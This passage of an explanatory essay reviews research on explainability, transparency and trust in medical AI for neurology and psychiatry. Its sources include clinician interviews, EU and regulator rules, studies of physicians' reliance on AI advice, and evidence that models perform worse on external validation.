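A maker who follows the standard may publish less but explain it better. Collins warned that large-scale releases usually can't meet the standard, because preparing data properly costs between 1% and 10% of research funding. The maker also doesn't have to open the black box if outsiders can assess a well-designed test of it.

Moore cites an argument by the economist Andrea Prat that gives some support to judging programs by their results. Prat argued that fund managers do worse when clients ask them to explain their strategy than when clients look only at yearly returns, because managers who must explain themselves do what the client considers appropriate. Developers who had to satisfy neurologists' ideas of how a program should reason might likewise sacrifice some accuracy. But experts may also have to interpret the results, because somebody must decide which scans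 contain new lesions before anyone can count the lesion program's mistakes.

### Who decides what is intelligible?

Starke wants programs that patients and physicians can understand, but he doesn't say who should judge whether a program is understandable. The maker has an interest in declaring its own leaflet clear. The Royal Society gave responsibility to recipients as well as providers, and admitted that some recipients are easier to serve than others. A drug regulator can specify exactly which data it wants from a clinical trial, but it is harder to work out what a patients' support group needs.

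With the lesion program, a patient may want to know whether her disease is active and how often such a result is wrong. Her neurologist also needs to know where the lesion is and whether the maker tested the program on similar patients and scanners. An auditor needs the program itself and a set of test scans, and a document written for the auditor could easily mislead the patient.

Moore suggests how patients might get a say. He argues that people rarely judge experts without help and instead rely on "trust proxies" who have looked into the matter more closely. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge the researchers, and its interests were closer to those of patients than the researchers' were. An MS charity could do something similar by asking its members to explain a flag in their own words and paying a statistician to check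 the error rates. Most patients would still depend on such intermediaries. The Royal Society accepted this for science generally, noting that non-experts have to rely on peer review to judge whether a source is competent.

### A stricter standard, and the rules so far

Joyce and colleagues ask for more than Starke does. They think a trustworthy program for mental health must be valid and reliable, and people must be able to understand its inputs, processing and outputs. They divide a program into a stage *f*, which turns the input **x** into features, and a stage *g*, which turns the features into the result *g*(*f*(**x**)). For MS, *f* might measure the size and brightness of each spot, and *g* might use those measurements to flag certain spots.

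They use "transparency" in their own sense, to mean that the inputs and features match how clinicians think or have a clinically meaningful interpretation. "Interpretability" concerns *g* and requires at least one of three things: someone can state the calculation, its parameters have a clinical meaning, or users can explore how the output changes with the input. Logistic regression meets all three. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). With logistic regression, Starke's weighted list would be an exact account of the program instead of an estimate.

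When only a neural network can extract the features, Joyce and colleagues would keep it as a separate module and leave the final decision to a simpler model. A black box with excellent published error rates could satisfy intelligent openness but would fail their standard if its features made no clinical sense. They argue that it is especially important to see how a program connects symptoms, diagnoses and causes in psychiatry, because these are only probabilistically related. This matters less for a lesion that a neurologist can inspect. They don't test whether understandable models are safer. Their survey also suggests that developers seldom check whether explanations help anyone. Of eight studies that applied "explainable" AI to brain imaging or electroencephalography, only three evaluated how people might use the explanations, and only in part.

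The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a legal duty that resembles intelligent openness. Makers of high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, must enable the organisations that use them to interpret the output. They must also supply clear instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. A hospital would therefore receive the lesion program's accuracy figures, but this duty doesn't extend to its patients. The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest.

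The American, Canadian and British device regulators published non-binding joint principles on transparency for machine learning devices in June 2024. They define transparency as the clear communication of appropriate information to the relevant audiences, which already includes much of what Starke proposes in place of transparency. The information should cover a device's intended use, development and performance, as well as its logic "when available". The regulators thus accept that a maker may be unable to explain how a program reaches its results, but they still expect the maker to report how well it performs.

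## What has research since 2021 found about explanations and trust?

Between April 2020 and July 2021, Starke interviewed people who develop and study machine learning for psychiatry. Some of them rejected the kind of explanation that his chapter recommends. Starke, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) published the results as *Explainability as fig leaf?* They had invited 26 experts at German and Swiss universities, and 15 took part. Ten were licensed physicians, and the other five had degrees in psychology or neuroscience. Starke spoke to each by phone or video for 25 to 66 minutes. He asked, among other things, whether doctors should use black boxes and what would make a program trustworthy. Only one expert knew of ethics guidelines such as the EU's.

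Some experts considered explanations essential. One said that a patient who receives a black-box prediction can only accept it and trust that the developers had good intentions and tested the system properly. This expert thought patients would then become "objects who can no longer understand where certain recommendations come from", which would be incompatible with their right to self-determination. Another wanted doctors and patients to be able to question a program and find out what it could not do.

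Others saw less need for explanations, because medicine already relies on things doctors don't fully understand. Many doctors use laboratory values without knowing how the laboratory produces them, and psychiatrists prescribe drugs whose mechanisms are unclear. One expert had no great objection to choosing a black box with 90% accuracy over an understandable model with 70%. Starke and his co-authors add that researchers increasingly doubt whether developers have to choose between accuracy and understandability.

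### Explanations as an excuse

The "fig leaf" in the title comes from an expert who accused developers of using explanations to hide poor data. The expert said that developers "just map some weights out somewhere" instead of testing a program on suitable groups of people, which is slow and expensive. This expert thought that users and patients need to know what data developers trained the program on, and that the weights are irrelevant to them. Another expert described explainability as a measuring instrument for developers, and said they should not leave it to users to check whether the weights look right.

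The same person doubted that "putting code online" would help, because researchers may run a few thousand models and report two. With so many attempts, some models will score well by luck, and readers who see only the final code cannot tell how many models failed first.

These objections conflict with the chapter's suggestion that doctors be given a weighted list of the inputs behind each recommendation. A neurologist using the multiple sclerosis program could have an accurate list and still not know that all the training scans came from one hospital. But the experts are objecting mainly to Starke's choice of example. Their objections fit the broader principle of intelligent openness, since outsiders need to know where the data came from before they can assess a claim about accuracy.

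Interviews with 15 people can reveal an objection and the reasons behind it, but not how common it is, and Starke and colleagues don't say how many experts held each view. They interviewed no patients and only two women. Starke already knew three of the participants, and some participants may have sounded more critical than usual because they were talking to an ethicist. The accusation that explanations hide bad data rests only on what participants said, because the researchers did not examine any program to check it.

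### What clinicians want from brain stimulators

A later study by Starke and two colleagues focused on doctors who work with closed-loop neurotechnology. A conventional deep brain stimulator, used mostly for Parkinson's disease, sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain at a strength that stays fixed between clinic visits. A closed-loop device reads brain signals and adjusts the pulses itself, so a mistake can affect the patient before any doctor sees it.

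For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland between August 2024 and January 2025. Nine of the 20 saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of parameters. Six said they were open to using an opaque system. The clinicians' strongest concerns, raised by 11 of them, were about the output and whether it was safe and helped patients. Seven wanted clear safety boundaries, for example to prevent dangerous stimulation while a patient is driving.

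The clinicians also cared about the training data. Four doubted that the data could cover the full range of symptoms, since tremor alone varies widely among people with Parkinson's disease. Nine thought charts and summary statistics would help them understand the data. Only three spontaneously asked for formal explanation methods, such as a ranking of the most important inputs.

One story from the interviews nevertheless supports such rankings. A clinician had worked with a start-up whose algorithm based its prediction on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised that the hormone was merely a sign of a drug given only to very sick patients. The clinician could object because the team knew which inputs the algorithm relied on. In neurotechnology, however, the inputs often mean little to doctors, because few are trained to read raw electrical recordings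 from the brain.

Schopp and colleagues also found that clinicians were more likely to trust recommendations that matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". Such agreement is a poor test of whether a program deserves trust, because clinicians who relied on it would trust a program that repeated their mistakes over one that corrected them.

The counts record only who raised a point, so a clinician who did not mention explanations may still have wanted them. Machine learning is still rare in these devices, so most participants were talking about systems they had not used. Patients, who might want different information, did not take part.

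Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026) then checked how often developers provide explanations at all. For *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, they searched five databases and analysed 161 studies of closed-loop devices. Only 14, or 9%, used explicit explanation methods. Six of these ranked or mapped the importance of inputs, and four used SHAP, a technique that calculates how much each input contributed to a result. They suggest this is partly because implants have small batteries and limited computing power, and because the devices must process brain signals in real time.

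The 9% figure probably makes the field look more opaque than it is, because 30 of the studies used linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that the authors class as interpretable and that may need no added explanation. It is more worrying that 53 studies reported on samples of fewer than five people, since no explanation can make up for so little data.

Schopp and colleagues call explainability "an ethical and epistemological imperative", although few of the clinicians they interviewed asked for it. They could reply that patients and regulators may need explanations for other reasons. But they concede that it is unclear how explanations would increase clinicians' confidence in a program.

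### Openness about design choices

*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions of 18 experts from computer science, medicine, philosophy and other fields. The group met in Lausanne in September 2022 and then worked out five cases in writing.

Starke led the case on brain-computer interfaces, about a robotic brace for people who have lost control of a hand after a stroke. The patient wears a cap that records the brain's electrical activity. When a program detects the intention to grasp, the brace moves the hand. In this case, the patient is the main person who has to trust the device, which may have to work at home as well as in a clinic. Patients may also fear that the device could extract other information from their brain signals.

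The panel concluded that trust in the brace depends on accuracy, privacy, developers without conflicts of interest, independent long-term technical support, and users who understand the technology well enough. Only the last requires an explanation. A patient might understand the program well and still be unwise to depend on a brace that nobody will repair.

The panel's clearest statement about transparency concerns a different case, software from the company Optum that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. It consistently gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, although it received no information about race. The panel thought that such software may not require "internal algorithmic transparency", but that its makers must be open about their design decisions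 and value choices. A list of the program's inputs might have reassured people, because race was not on it, but an expert who was told that the program predicted costs rather than illness would have known where to look for the bias.

This position is close to the chapter's, but the panel did not hold it consistently. In its general discussion, the panel described openness about a system's "internal workings" as crucial in all five cases. Its conclusions are also expert opinion, not measurements of what patients or doctors do. The organisers recruited people who already worked on trust in AI, 16 of the 18 members were based in Europe, and patients again took no part. The panel agreed with Starke's earlier work that institutions should try to deserve trust instead of merely increasing it.

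### What a useful explanation might contain

In *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026) describe what doctors should receive instead of technical detail. For example, a program might recommend the first stimulator settings (the strength, length and frequency of the pulses) for a patient with Parkinson's disease. The explanation would identify the patient data behind the recommendation, how well similar settings had worked before, and what side effects they had caused. It would also cite relevant research and describe the expected benefit and safety considerations. A regulator would get detailed documentation of the model, and the patient would get a short rationale.

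Most of this list concerns the evidence for a recommendation rather than how the algorithm works, so it comes closer to intelligent openness than a table of weights does. The authors also want the system to record every disagreement between doctor and program, which would help engineers find errors. However, they illustrate their design with invented data and do not report testing it.

### More trust or better-placed trust?

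Explanations often increase trust. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians' trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured the effect on decisions. But many of these studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help. In one, neurosurgical diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations, but the AI's advice alone might have produced much of that gain.

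Trust can also increase without becoming better placed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A doctor who accepts every recommendation trusts the program completely but lacks this ability. Researchers therefore have to measure people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

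An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the separation matters. When the AI's advice was correct, explanations raised the share of cases in which participants followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations still improved the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. If a program is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their average score.

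*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. These citations are similar to the research citations in the proposal for brain stimulators. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the program's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the program's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

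In the most important cases, the physician was right at first and the program was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the program's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support it. Evidence that doctors can read and check may therefore mislead them more than a recommendation alone would.

This result is weaker than the percentages (92% and 34.8%) suggest, because it rests on 48 decisions and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Every physician also saw citations, so the study cannot show how they would have done without any.

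Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment, dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 85.6% of the relevant cases but gave up their own wrong answers for correct advice in only 10%. More trust would have helped them, but only when the advice was correct.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally led clinicians to accept incorrect advice. The evidence does not justify a general claim that explanations help or harm, but it gives reason to doubt that doctors will notice a program's mistakes just because they have been given an explanation.

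The problem may be worse in psychiatry, where doctors often cannot check an explanation by looking at a scan. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, give the example of a program that predicts a high risk of suicide and lists the patient's "history of suicidality" as the reason. No one can verify that this history is what matters for the patient now, even though the explanation sounds sensible.

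### Testing programs on other people's patients

The experts who complained about fig leaves wanted better data and external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from people and places not used to build it. In psychiatry, performance has usually fallen in these tests. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, covers models that predict how well people with psychosis will manage in areas such as work. Only four of its studies included external validation, and all four models did worse on the new data. One lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while another's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 78.9% to 59.3%, when guessing would give 50%.

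Predicting who will develop psychosis, a task Starke's chapter discusses, has run into the same difficulty. In *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning*, researchers applied their approach to an independent dataset and did better than chance. But they fell short of the level they considered necessary for clinical use, which was for 80% of positive predictions and 80% of negative predictions to be right. Most of the models had trouble identifying the people who did become psychotic, the group doctors most need to find.

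Nobody knows how much worse many programs would perform on new data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a systematic review of 264 studies, found independent external validation in only 7.6% of them. Just ten studies gave figures for comparing performance on the old and new data.

An explanation of the model whose balanced accuracy fell to 59.3% would probably not have revealed the problem to a doctor. The model made its calculations the same way for both groups of patients, but patterns that had been useful in the first group were much less useful in the second. A program's competence, which is Starke's first condition for trustworthiness, depends on how well the program suits the patients it is used on.

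External validation can mislead doctors too. One of the experts in Starke and colleagues' interviews suspected that many "external" tests are not independent. The developers often have the second dataset from the start and may adjust the model after seeing how it performs there. Even an independent test in one new hospital is weak evidence of how the program will perform in a third hospital with different scanners and patients. If the program fails there, an explanation may help engineers find the cause, such as the program having learned to recognise the scanner.
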